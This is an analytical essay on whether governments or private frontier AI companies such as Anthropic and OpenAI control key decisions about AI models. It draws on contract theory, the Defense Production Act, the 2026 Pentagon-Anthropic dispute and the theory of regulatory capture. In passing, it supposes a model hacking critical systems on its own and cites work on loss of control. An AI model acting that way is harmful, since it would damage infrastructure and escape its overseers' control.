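# Who controls frontier AI when governments rely on private national champions

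## What a national champion is and what it means to control one

A national champion is a firm that a government favours and relies on for a capability it considers strategic. The firm is usually privately owned and works for its shareholders, but the government also expects it to serve the national interest and supports it with orders, money or protection from competition. Governments have backed national champions in telephone networks, aircraft and computer chips, and France built much of its postwar industrial strategy on them.

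Frontier AI is a recent addition to the industries in which governments rely on private national champions. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and sell access to them, which governments buy for military and administrative work. Observers disagree about who ends up in charge. Some think the companies become instruments of state policy. Others think they keep their autonomy because governments need what only they can make. Still others expect control to shift with circumstances, above all with how easily each side could replace the other. Comparing these views requires knowing what makes a firm a champion and which decisions "control" refers to.

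### Titles and reliance

Some governments name their champions. In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build large language models with domestic technology (The Korea Times, 2025, *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*). LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, Upstage and NC AI each led one. The teams shared 200 billion won (roughly $150 million) in data, computing power and other support, and the ministry planned to let the chosen firms call themselves "K-AI" companies. Kakao and KT, two of the country's best-known technology firms, applied and lost. Chosen firms can also lose their place. By October 2026 three teams remained (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*), and the ministry expected to cut them to two in February (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign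 model project*).

No American frontier AI company formally holds the title of national champion. A company gains that status when the government relies on it. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal apply the term to the leading American AI firms and attribute the status to their dominance and market power. They report the usual argument that the United States must depend on its leading companies to stay ahead of China, so any restraint on those companies helps China. They respond that depending on firms with so much market power is itself a security risk, and they propose publicly owned computing and models alongside utility-style regulation. Market power is probably not enough to make a firm a national champion, though, because a firm could dominate a market that doesn't matter to national defence, such as soft drinks.

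Outsiders can also treat a company as a champion before its own government does. The German broadcaster DW observes that Mistral, a French developer, comes up whenever people discuss future European technology champions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about AI, cites a more serious case, in which Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Such a firm may attract suspicion, and perhaps espionage, from a rival state, whatever its relations with Washington.

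### How governments support and bind champions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, has catalogued the methods twice. *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) focuses on how governments create champions and protect them from rivals. *Pro-competitive Industrial Policy* (2024) classifies a wider range of policy instruments, from tax credits to public purchasing. The table also shows what control over the company each instrument gives the government afterwards.

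| Instrument | How it works | What hold it gives the government |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The government buys the firm's products, sometimes under rules that favour domestic suppliers. | It can set contract terms, cancel, or buy elsewhere. |
| Subsidy and tax relief | The government pays part of the firm's costs or collects less tax from it. | It can attach conditions or stop paying. |
| Loans and guarantees | The government lends to the firm, or promises to repay its lenders if it defaults. | It can refuse further credit. |
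| Equity | The government buys shares in the firm. | It votes as a shareholder, in proportion to its stake. |
| Golden share | The government keeps a special share with a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale of the company. | It can block those decisions but cannot start new ones. |
| Licences | The government forbids an activity, such as exporting a technology, unless the firm has its permission. | It can refuse or withdraw permission. |
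| Protection from rivals | The government blocks foreign takeovers, arranges domestic mergers or exempts the firm from antitrust law. | It can let competitors in. |

Most of these instruments both help a firm and constrain it. Brazil's aircraft maker Embraer, which the state founded in 1969 and privatised in 1994, grew with the help of subsidies and preferential purchasing, and aircraft had become Brazil's top export product by the time of the 2009 roundtable. A golden share, by contrast, gives the firm nothing. British governments devised it in the 1980s to keep a veto over companies they were selling. South Korea is now adding equity to its grants. Its new frontier project, which starts in 2027, will invest 4.7 trillion won in shares, of which 3.9 trillion will pay for 10,000 Nvidia processors and the rest for training data. Nam reports that participating companies must match the state's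 money with private funds.

The OECD's *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026) puts subsidies in 15 key industrial sectors at $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3% of firms' sales. Martín Espejo (2026), writing for the trade-policy monitor Global Trade Alert, finds that industrial policy earlier aimed mainly at economic recovery but since 2020 has become entangled with security and geopolitical rivalry. The 2009 background paper judged the economic case for champions weak, partly because governments are poor at picking winners. A government that wants a secure domestic supplier may still back a champion, even if doing so is inefficient.

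### Ownership and control

Of these instruments, only equity and golden shares make the government an owner. Control here means the power to enforce a particular decision. A government can decide where a firm may sell without owning any shares, and it may own a large stake in a firm whose managers make every important decision.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, the economists Grossman and Hart (1986) explain why ownership matters. Contracts can't easily cover every situation, and the owner of an asset holds whatever rights over it the contract leaves out. Grossman and Hart call these residual rights of control. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If new information makes a second print run profitable and the contract doesn't mention one, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more copies.

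Their model has two periods. In the first, two firms sign a contract that can only allocate ownership, and each manager then invests in the relationship. In the second, the circumstances become clear and someone must make production decisions that were too complicated to write down earlier. Each firm's owner makes that firm's decisions unless the two sides strike a new bargain. Grossman and Hart assume that both sides know the same facts and can bargain at no cost, so they always reach the efficient decision. Ownership changes how they divide the gain, so a printer who can refuse the second run gets more for it than one who cannot. Both managers foresee this, and a manager who expects to do badly in the later bargaining invests less at the start. Buying out a supplier therefore weakens its manager's incentive to invest.

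If the printer is an AI company and the publisher is a defence ministry, the contract will name some uses of the model and miss others, and by default the company decides about the ones it missed. The analogy is imperfect in two ways. Grossman and Hart virtually equate ownership with control, which suits a printing press better than a model that one firm trains, a second hosts and a third party can ban from export. They also remark that an owner keeps only those rights that the government or someone else has not taken by force. That proviso hardly ever matters between a printer and a publisher, but it matters a great deal when the customer is a government that can change the law under which the supplier holds its rights.

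Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, apply the idea to public services and ask what a private contractor does with the freedom that an incomplete contract leaves. In their model, the contractor puts effort e into cutting costs and effort i into raising quality, and no contract can specify either. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), while the other kind of effort raises quality by β(i). Cost-cutting is socially optimal where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, so that the saving from one more unit of effort, minus the harm to quality, equals the cost of that unit. A contractor who owns the facility can cut costs without approval. He keeps the whole saving and bears none of the harm, so he continues until c′(e) = 1, which is too far. To profit from better quality, he has to negotiate with the government and gets half the gain, so he puts too little effort into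 it, though generally more than a government employee, who needs approval for either kind of change.

Their example is a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, which a company called ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified the types of worker to hire, but loosely enough that ESMOR could employ people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The case is only suggestive, because ESMOR also broke its training obligations outright, which is a failure of enforcement more than a gap in the contract. Hart and colleagues also concede that systematic evidence on private prisons is lacking.

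They prefer private firms for weapons, because a government can write performance requirements for a weapon and because innovation matters so much. They prefer the state for foreign policy and the armed forces, because a government often needs to change course and a private owner could charge for every change, or withhold the weapons in an emergency. Frontier AI partly resembles both cases. Innovation is fast and private companies lead it, which favours buying from them. But nobody can write a performance specification for everything a general-purpose model might do, and an official who wants a new use may have to go back to the supplier. It also looks as if a company in a hurry could cut back on safety testing without breaching its contract.

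Hart and colleagues start with a government that wants what society wants and a contractor tempted to cut quality. When they relax these assumptions, they consider corruption and patronage. With AI, the company may instead insist on a limit that the government wants to remove, an important possibility that the theory leaves out.

### Six decisions

Control over frontier AI is easier to trace when split into separate decisions, since different parties can have the final say on each. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute study of relations between AI companies and governments, describes recent disputes over several of these decisions.

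1. What to train: which models to build, with how much computing power and for what purpose. A government can steer this with money, as South Korea does when it pays for models that its firms build from scratch.
2. Whom to serve: which customers, countries and nationalities get access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
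3. Which uses to forbid. Companies do this through usage restrictions, which are contract terms that bar a customer from certain uses of a model.
4. When to release a model, and whether to begin with a small group. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 after the Trump administration asked it to.
5. When to withdraw a model that is already in use.
6. Who holds the model files. These contain the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

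The decisions affect one another. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so an order about whom to serve led it to withdraw both models from everyone. The last decision on the list can take away the power to make several of the others. Several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and a developer that has done so can no longer withdraw the model or choose who uses it. A customer that runs a private copy on its own machines may also be able to ignore a usage restriction that the company could enforce if it ran the model itself and could switch it off. Hart and colleagues note that a company leasing a prison from the state has the residual rights during the lease, so the right to use an asset can matter more than the title to it.

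Somebody also has to interpret usage restrictions, and terms such as "autonomous weapon" or "human in the loop" have no settled meaning. Fried argues that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in 2026 was chiefly about who would define and enforce such terms. In Grossman and Hart's language, the right to interpret a vague clause is a residual right, and a contract can list every forbidden use and still leave open who holds that right.

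### Safety commitments

A safety commitment is an AI company's promise about what it will test, restrict, report or refuse to do in order to limit harm from its models. It covers the decisions above, most often release and forbidden uses. How much it binds the company depends on its form.

The weakest form of control is a policy that a company adopts voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for deciding when a model's risks are intolerable. A company can rewrite its framework, and the main penalty for ignoring it is embarrassment.

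A contract term is stronger than a published policy because the other party can enforce it in court, but it covers only that customer and lasts only as long as the contract. It also gives the customer a more direct reason to press for its removal.

Agreements between companies and governments are harder to classify. Fried describes an executive order of June 2026 as requiring American AI companies to give the federal government access to new models before public release. Yet she reports that the government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's two models after the company reportedly agreed to a framework for such access. If the order had already compelled access, the company would have had little to agree to. In practice, early access seems to have depended on companies consenting under pressure.

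Some commitments are legally binding. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each developer still writes most of its own commitments, but the state can fine it for breaking them.

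### How far governments relied on private models by 2025

The clearest measure of American reliance on private AI companies is a set of defence contracts announced on 14 July 2025. The US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to help the department develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, for war-fighting, intelligence and office work.

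A ceiling is the most that the department may spend, so the four contracts show its intentions more than its actual spending. The rest of the announcement is better evidence of dependence. CDAO was already giving the military's combatant commands and the Joint Staff access to commercial models through an Army system, and had put models in its main data platforms, including the Maven Smart System. It called this a "commercial-first approach", meaning that the department would look to buy before building.

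Contractors already make most American military systems, as Patell and Guest point out. But a maker of fighter jets has few customers apart from governments, whereas an AI company sells much the same product to millions of people and businesses. The prison model assumes a contractor with no other customers, and an AI company can do without a military contract more easily than such a contractor could. The Pentagon had also spread its orders over four suppliers, which made each of them easier to replace.

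In the same month, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company with permission to run its models on classified American networks, according to Fried. As part of that agreement, the Pentagon accepted restrictions on using the models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Early in 2026, it asked Anthropic to drop them.

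## The view that champions become instruments of the state

Some observers had expected a demand like the Pentagon's. They think a government leaves a technology in private hands only until it matters to national security, then takes over the decisions it cares about. Some of them expect a state project like the one that built the atomic bomb, while others expect the companies to stay private as officials gain more and more say over them.

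### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he expected the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

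Aschenbrenner reasons from two precedents. In early 2020 American officials played down Covid, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP to deal with it. The atomic bomb took longer. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941, by which time most scientists thought a bomb was possible. He expects a similar sequence with AI, perhaps after a model hacks critical systems on its own. He also thinks that no private company can protect its models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, and that this alone makes a government project necessary.

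The project need not involve public ownership. Aschenbrenner suggests that AI companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud providers. He admits that this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since firms that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished weapon.

His deadline hasn't passed, but in December 2026 the leading companies are still separate private firms. The Manhattan Project is also a doubtful model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the US government borrowed to pay for the bomb, hid the money from Congress and gave the project priority access to materials in something close to a command economy. The paper calls a state-run AI equivalent very unlikely because of the cost, the legal challenges and the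 government's lack of recent experience. Frontier AI also already has private investors, which the bomb did not.

### Control without ownership

A government could get much of what Aschenbrenner describes without a government project. Under soft nationalization, a company stays privately owned while the state gains influence over it through contracts, licences, reporting duties and security rules. The argument for this approach is that a government can control a company without owning it. Officials care a great deal about a few uses of AI, such as cyberattacks and weapons design, and about keeping the best models from rivals, but much less about how an insurer answers its customers' emails. They can therefore put pressure on the company over the few things that matter to them and leave the rest of the business alone. Ownership would add little control, and it would bring lawsuits, a consumer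 business to run and compensation claims that could be very large, since Google DeepMind's parent company alone is worth more than a trillion dollars.

The state would mostly take over three of the six decisions that make up control: whom to serve, which uses to forbid and when to release models. The company would keep its shareholders and profits, but its residual rights would shrink whenever the government changed the rules.

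The idea can be applied too broadly. Banks and drug makers also face licences, inspections and compulsory reports, and few people would call them instruments of the state. The test should be whether officials get their way on important decisions when the company objects.

### Stages and triggers

An essay of June 2026, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, sets out how state control might grow in the United States:

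1. Visibility. Companies report on their models, computing clusters and accidents, and officials test the models.
2. Conditional permission. Officials gain a say over some releases, especially of models that could help with hacking or biological weapons. They may also limit who can use a model or whether its weights can leave the company.
3. Operational integration. Companies develop models in classified facilities and come to depend on defence and intelligence contracts. The government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power.
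4. Seizure, if the earlier stages fail to satisfy the government or a crisis strikes.

The essay places the United States early on this path. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to give the government safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. Unlike Fried, the essay describes early government access under the June 2026 order as voluntary, through a 30-day channel, and says the order rejects licensing. It adds that AI executives reportedly feel they have to take part anyway.

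Events have not followed the sequence neatly. Anthropic's work on classified networks began almost a year before the order on early access. A company can evidently reach parts of the third stage by selling to the government, before officials have gained any say over its releases.

Four developments could push Washington further. A model might plainly cross a dangerous threshold, for instance by finding unknown software flaws or making biological engineering much easier. Officials might learn about a training run or release too late. The military might come to depend on frontier models so heavily that it demands the right to override the companies. Or there might be a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

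According to the essay, Anthropic's Mythos model was an early case of the first trigger. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The essay argues that a company that does this has already accepted the main premise of state control, which is that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the case because it relies on the companies' own statements.

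The triggers are vague, though. By June, the US National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Military dependence had arguably begun too, but nobody had seized anything.

### The legal powers and their limits

The best-known power is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the president use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in funding under the Act for 2027. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have made a wartime law into a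 general tool of economic intervention.

The Act has large gaps, however, as a tool for directing an AI company. It once let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority to head off a strike. To use priority orders, the president must find that a material is scarce and critical, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Computing power may qualify, but a finished model is harder to call scarce, since a company can copy it at almost no cost.

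Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that what the government could compel depended on the exact demand, and that the statute's ambiguities helped both sides. Putting the Pentagon first in the queue for an existing model looks like an ordinary priority order, but making a company train a different model does not. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who worked at a frontier AI company for a few years, notes that it is unclear whether the Act can force a company to make a new product, even one as simple as a mask.

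The Act is also temporary, and most of its powers lapsed for part of late 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the next expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The stopgap funding law expires the same day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support.

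Export controls can restrict access, which the Act can't do. Officials can require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad or shows it to a foreign national at home, which lets them threaten its overseas sales and the work of its foreign staff. But a licence rule can't make a company build a model or drop a usage restriction, and it generally doesn't reach technology that a developer has already published. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that no agency may restrict online access to models, block the publication of weights or classify AI research without explicit authority from Congress. The order restricting Anthropic's two models came nine months later, so officials may act well before the law is settled.

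The government has wide discretion over security clearances, and American courts seldom second-guess it. A company needs cleared staff and facilities for classified work, and jhallard suggests that officials could extend the requirement to more kinds of AI work while exempting the companies they favour. Researchers on visas would be especially exposed. A company that does no classified work can mostly ignore this pressure, unless officials manage to classify its existing work.

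The government can also stop buying from a company, or go further and designate it a supply-chain risk to keep it out of defence work, as it did to Anthropic in February 2026. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, predicted that the measure would fail in court, and Anthropic complained in its lawsuit that officials had given no notice, hearing or reasoned explanation. Exclusion also deprives the government of a supplier. Purchasing rules may achieve more with less trouble. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes new federal standards that require irrevocable rights of use for the government. In Grossman and Hart's terms, a company that accepts this sells a residual right, and can't later withdraw the model over a use it dislikes.

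The president's emergency economic powers come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, which could affect an AI company's foreign investors and customers. The act does not give the president general power to run an American company or regulate purely domestic business.

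These laws are much better at stopping a company from acting than at making it act. They support the instrument view better for decisions about customers and releases than for decisions about training. Jhallard replies that a determined government can rewrite the law. That may be true in a crisis, but Congress would have to pass the change, and the House committee's bill would narrow the president's powers.

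### Whether governments should decide

Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting state control, but he also defends it. He regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a military weapon, and thinks democratic governments should command weapons of that power. He argues that courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He doesn't want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which Congress and even the vice president knew nothing about, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of a government AI project.

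*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) bases its case on espionage, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company. It reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, starts from distrust of the companies' owners. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with "oligarchs". His first example is a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only when the expected harm exceeded 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who worries that the companies are too weak to resist China, Ackerman worries that the public is too weak to restrain them. His complaint is also hard to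 reconcile with the prediction that the state is taking over, since he calls for nationalization because he thinks a handful of owners still control AI.

Barnett and Scher accept this prediction but oppose a US national project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, they see no credible way for light regulation to last once AI becomes militarily and economically important. But they think a national project would carry a high risk of war, loss of control over the AI, and locking in a bad regime. They would rather build the international means to halt development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts from a scenario of government control and proposes seven features to make it less dangerous.

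### What a government gets by force

Even a government with ample legal power may not be able to make researchers do good work. Jhallard illustrates this with a hypothetical escalation between Washington and Anthropic. The government forces the company to supply an existing model on its terms, but that model is out of date within a quarter. The government then obtains the newest model, which refuses some military tasks because of how Anthropic trained it, so the government compels the company to retrain it.

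At this point senior staff begin to leave. Many are already rich, and they can join a rival at once because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Their departure forces reorganisations that slow the remaining staff. Investors start to price in political risk, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees those debts in return for board seats and imposes clearance rules that divide the workforce, but the company it now controls has lost its lead.

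The story is a thought experiment, but parts of it have some support. Meta hired star researchers on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, when jhallard wrote, still hadn't rejoined the leading American companies. That suggests it is hard to build a good team even with willing recruits. The Cairo Review essay makes a similar point about China, which can compel its companies more easily but still needs their engineers to do their best. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls over frontier AI, considers the companies financially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings.

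## The view that champions keep their autonomy

If a government gains so little from compulsion, officials may have to leave companies alone. People who take this view expect a champion to keep the final say over most of its decisions, and perhaps to influence the officials who oversee it. They give four reasons. The company understands its technology better than its overseers do. The government can't risk letting it fail. The company helps to shape the rules that govern it. Finally, it can sell to other customers and countries, and its staff could easily work elsewhere.

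### Knowledge

Regulators learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that the leading companies have most of the insight into the models' strengths and weaknesses. He compares private American investment in AI, more than $109 billion in 2024, with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. This overstates the gap because it leaves out defence research, but the gap is still very large.

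*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators who know less than the firms find it hard not to defer to them, even when nobody is corrupt. The result is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the officials who regulate it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, a knowledge gap and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and frontier AI has all three.

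Evidence that companies swamp regulators with information is weaker. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators by controlling their information. But companies also brief officials in private, which a study of public comments can't measure.

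Knowing more than officials probably helps a company most with decisions about training and release, because officials can't object to a danger they haven't heard of. It helps much less with uses the company forbids. The Pentagon, for example, already knew what it wanted to do with Anthropic's model.

### Dependence

A government that has built a company's products into its daily work will hesitate to punish the company and may have to rescue it. Sitaraman and Pascal trace part of this dependence to the federal habit of contracting out technical work, which they blame for high fees, failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act website, and a loss of skill inside government. An agency without its own engineers also struggles to judge what it is buying.

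A government can depend on a company that it considers a risk. Segal points out that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the company's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict*, a column in the Oman Observer, suggests that one possible outcome is a "too-big-to-fail symbiosis" between AI companies and the government.

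But a government rescue that keeps a company running may not keep its managers in charge. In jhallard's scenario, the government guarantees Anthropic's debts and gets board seats in return. Washington's long dependence on Boeing raises the same problem. Being indispensable seems to protect a company's product more than its managers' control over how customers may use it.

### Shaping the rules

The classic account of how companies influence regulation is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Economists have associated the phrase "regulatory capture" with Stigler ever since, although he never used it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

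Stigler starts from the fact that only the state can lawfully coerce people. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its products, or fix prices. It often prefers entry barriers over cash, because new entrants would claim a share of any subsidy. His example is the quota system for imported oil, which its defenders justified on national defence grounds. The quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Stigler notes that a tariff would have served national defence more cheaply, since the Treasury would have kept the revenue.

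Voters tolerate such schemes because each one costs them too little to be worth studying. The industry has a great deal at stake and will fund the opponents of any politician who refuses it. A few large firms can also organise more easily than many small ones.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long (so that trucks competed less) and where roads were good. The data matched all three expectations, and the three factors together explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

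His second test, on the licensing of occupations, gave weak results, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a more moderate version from the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts that rules may improve health or safety but notes that they can still favour large firms. After the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, for instance, many smaller banks closed because they couldn't afford to comply. A frontier AI company might therefore gain from strict safety rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

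Stigler's theory suggests that AI companies are well placed to influence safety laws, because they are few and rich and the public's interest in model testing is spread thinly. But Stigler also expected an industry to do badly against an organised opponent with a lot to lose. A defence ministry that wants to use a model is such an opponent, so the theory gives more reason to expect companies to keep their autonomy over release rules than over military uses.

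### National security as a lobbying argument

AI companies, like oil refiners, have appealed to national defence when seeking favourable policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects what they wrote in early 2025 when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, and warned that energy problems might force American developers to move abroad. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly, so not all its requests were for less oversight.

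Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying claim that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He thinks the claim fails even if winning is the goal. He doubts that racing without safety rules would produce a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

The filings show that companies asked for lighter rules, but not that the requests worked. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote in March 2025, after Trump had rescinded President Biden's AI order in January, so their filings can't have caused that decision, though earlier lobbying might have. Google also quoted the administration's own goal of "global AI dominance". Senator Ted Cruz and Vice President Vance were already making the same case against regulation, so the companies may have told officials what they wanted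 to hear.

The companies mostly lost on state laws. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but it never became law, and California adopted its frontier AI act that September. The executive order of June 2026 looks more like a success for them. If the Cairo Review essay is right that the order rejects licensing and leaves early access voluntary, the order resembles what OpenAI had proposed. But that same month, officials ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of two models.

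Governments can regulate lightly even when companies have little influence over them. In 2023 China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and content controls. Abiri cites scholars who think Beijing wanted to help its firms compete. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command there.

Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule may match a group's wishes without that group having captured the regulator, and a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. A dispute in which officials changed course after a company opposed what they wanted would be better evidence of influence. Nvidia's lobbying over chip exports is closer to that than anything in the 2025 filings.

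### Customers, countries and staff

Having many private customers makes it easier for an AI company to give up a military contract, and those customers may also reward it for refusing government demands. The British magazine Prospect reports that Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon what it wanted probably won the company some new customers.

Companies can also threaten to leave a country. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe Australia's 2021 proposal to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the two sides reached an agreement. Google's threat was credible because it could leave Australia and keep operating elsewhere. When Musk refused to extend Starlink to Crimea, he was also refusing a foreign government. An American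 AI company would find it much harder to leave the United States, where it has its headquarters, most of its staff and much of its computing power.

However, foreign customers give a company some protection from its own government. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that foreign governments and firms may look elsewhere if they start to see American AI as unreliable. The European Union launched a programme the same month to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Washington wants the world to use American AI, so driving buyers away would work against its own aim. But the company would lose those sales too, and officials may care more about winning the dispute.

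Staff have made a company refuse its government at least once. Fried recalls that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI programme, in 2018 after employees protested. But Google later dropped the pledge it had made that year not to use AI for weapons, which Abiri reads as a move towards Washington's security priorities.

### Companies as sovereigns

Ian Bremmer, who heads the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in 2021 that the world had reached a "technopolar moment", in which a few technology companies rival states for geopolitical influence. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he says these companies hold a form of sovereignty over digital space because they created it and write its rules. Older giants such as the East India Company, by contrast, worked in physical territory and through governments.

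His main example is how technology companies responded to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. Nobody in government ordered them to, but they were acting against a president with two weeks left in office, which is easier than defying one at the start of a term.

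Bremmer conceded from the start that companies exist only because states' laws create them, and that their servers, money and employees are in territory that states control. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* added that governments can break up technology companies, which have no such power over governments.

Bremmer (2025) revises his thesis in *The Technopolar Paradox*. He describes a world split between a China that fully controls its technology firms and a United States where technology firms increasingly shape policy. Some American technology leaders who once hoped to escape the state now try to capture it. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping to elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024, and then received sweeping power over federal staff and spending. Bremmer says this inverts the national champion model, because policy now serves the companies' private aims.

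Bremmer also acknowledged that the arrangement might not last, and Musk left the government within weeks. Bremmer has given up part of his original claim, too. He now says that AI and other frontier technologies need state backing to grow, which makes good relations with Washington necessary. A company that depends on the state in this way may be influential, but it is hard to call it sovereign. Musk's access was also personal, and he had his own companies, so it did nothing for rivals such as Anthropic.

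### Whether the companies should keep control

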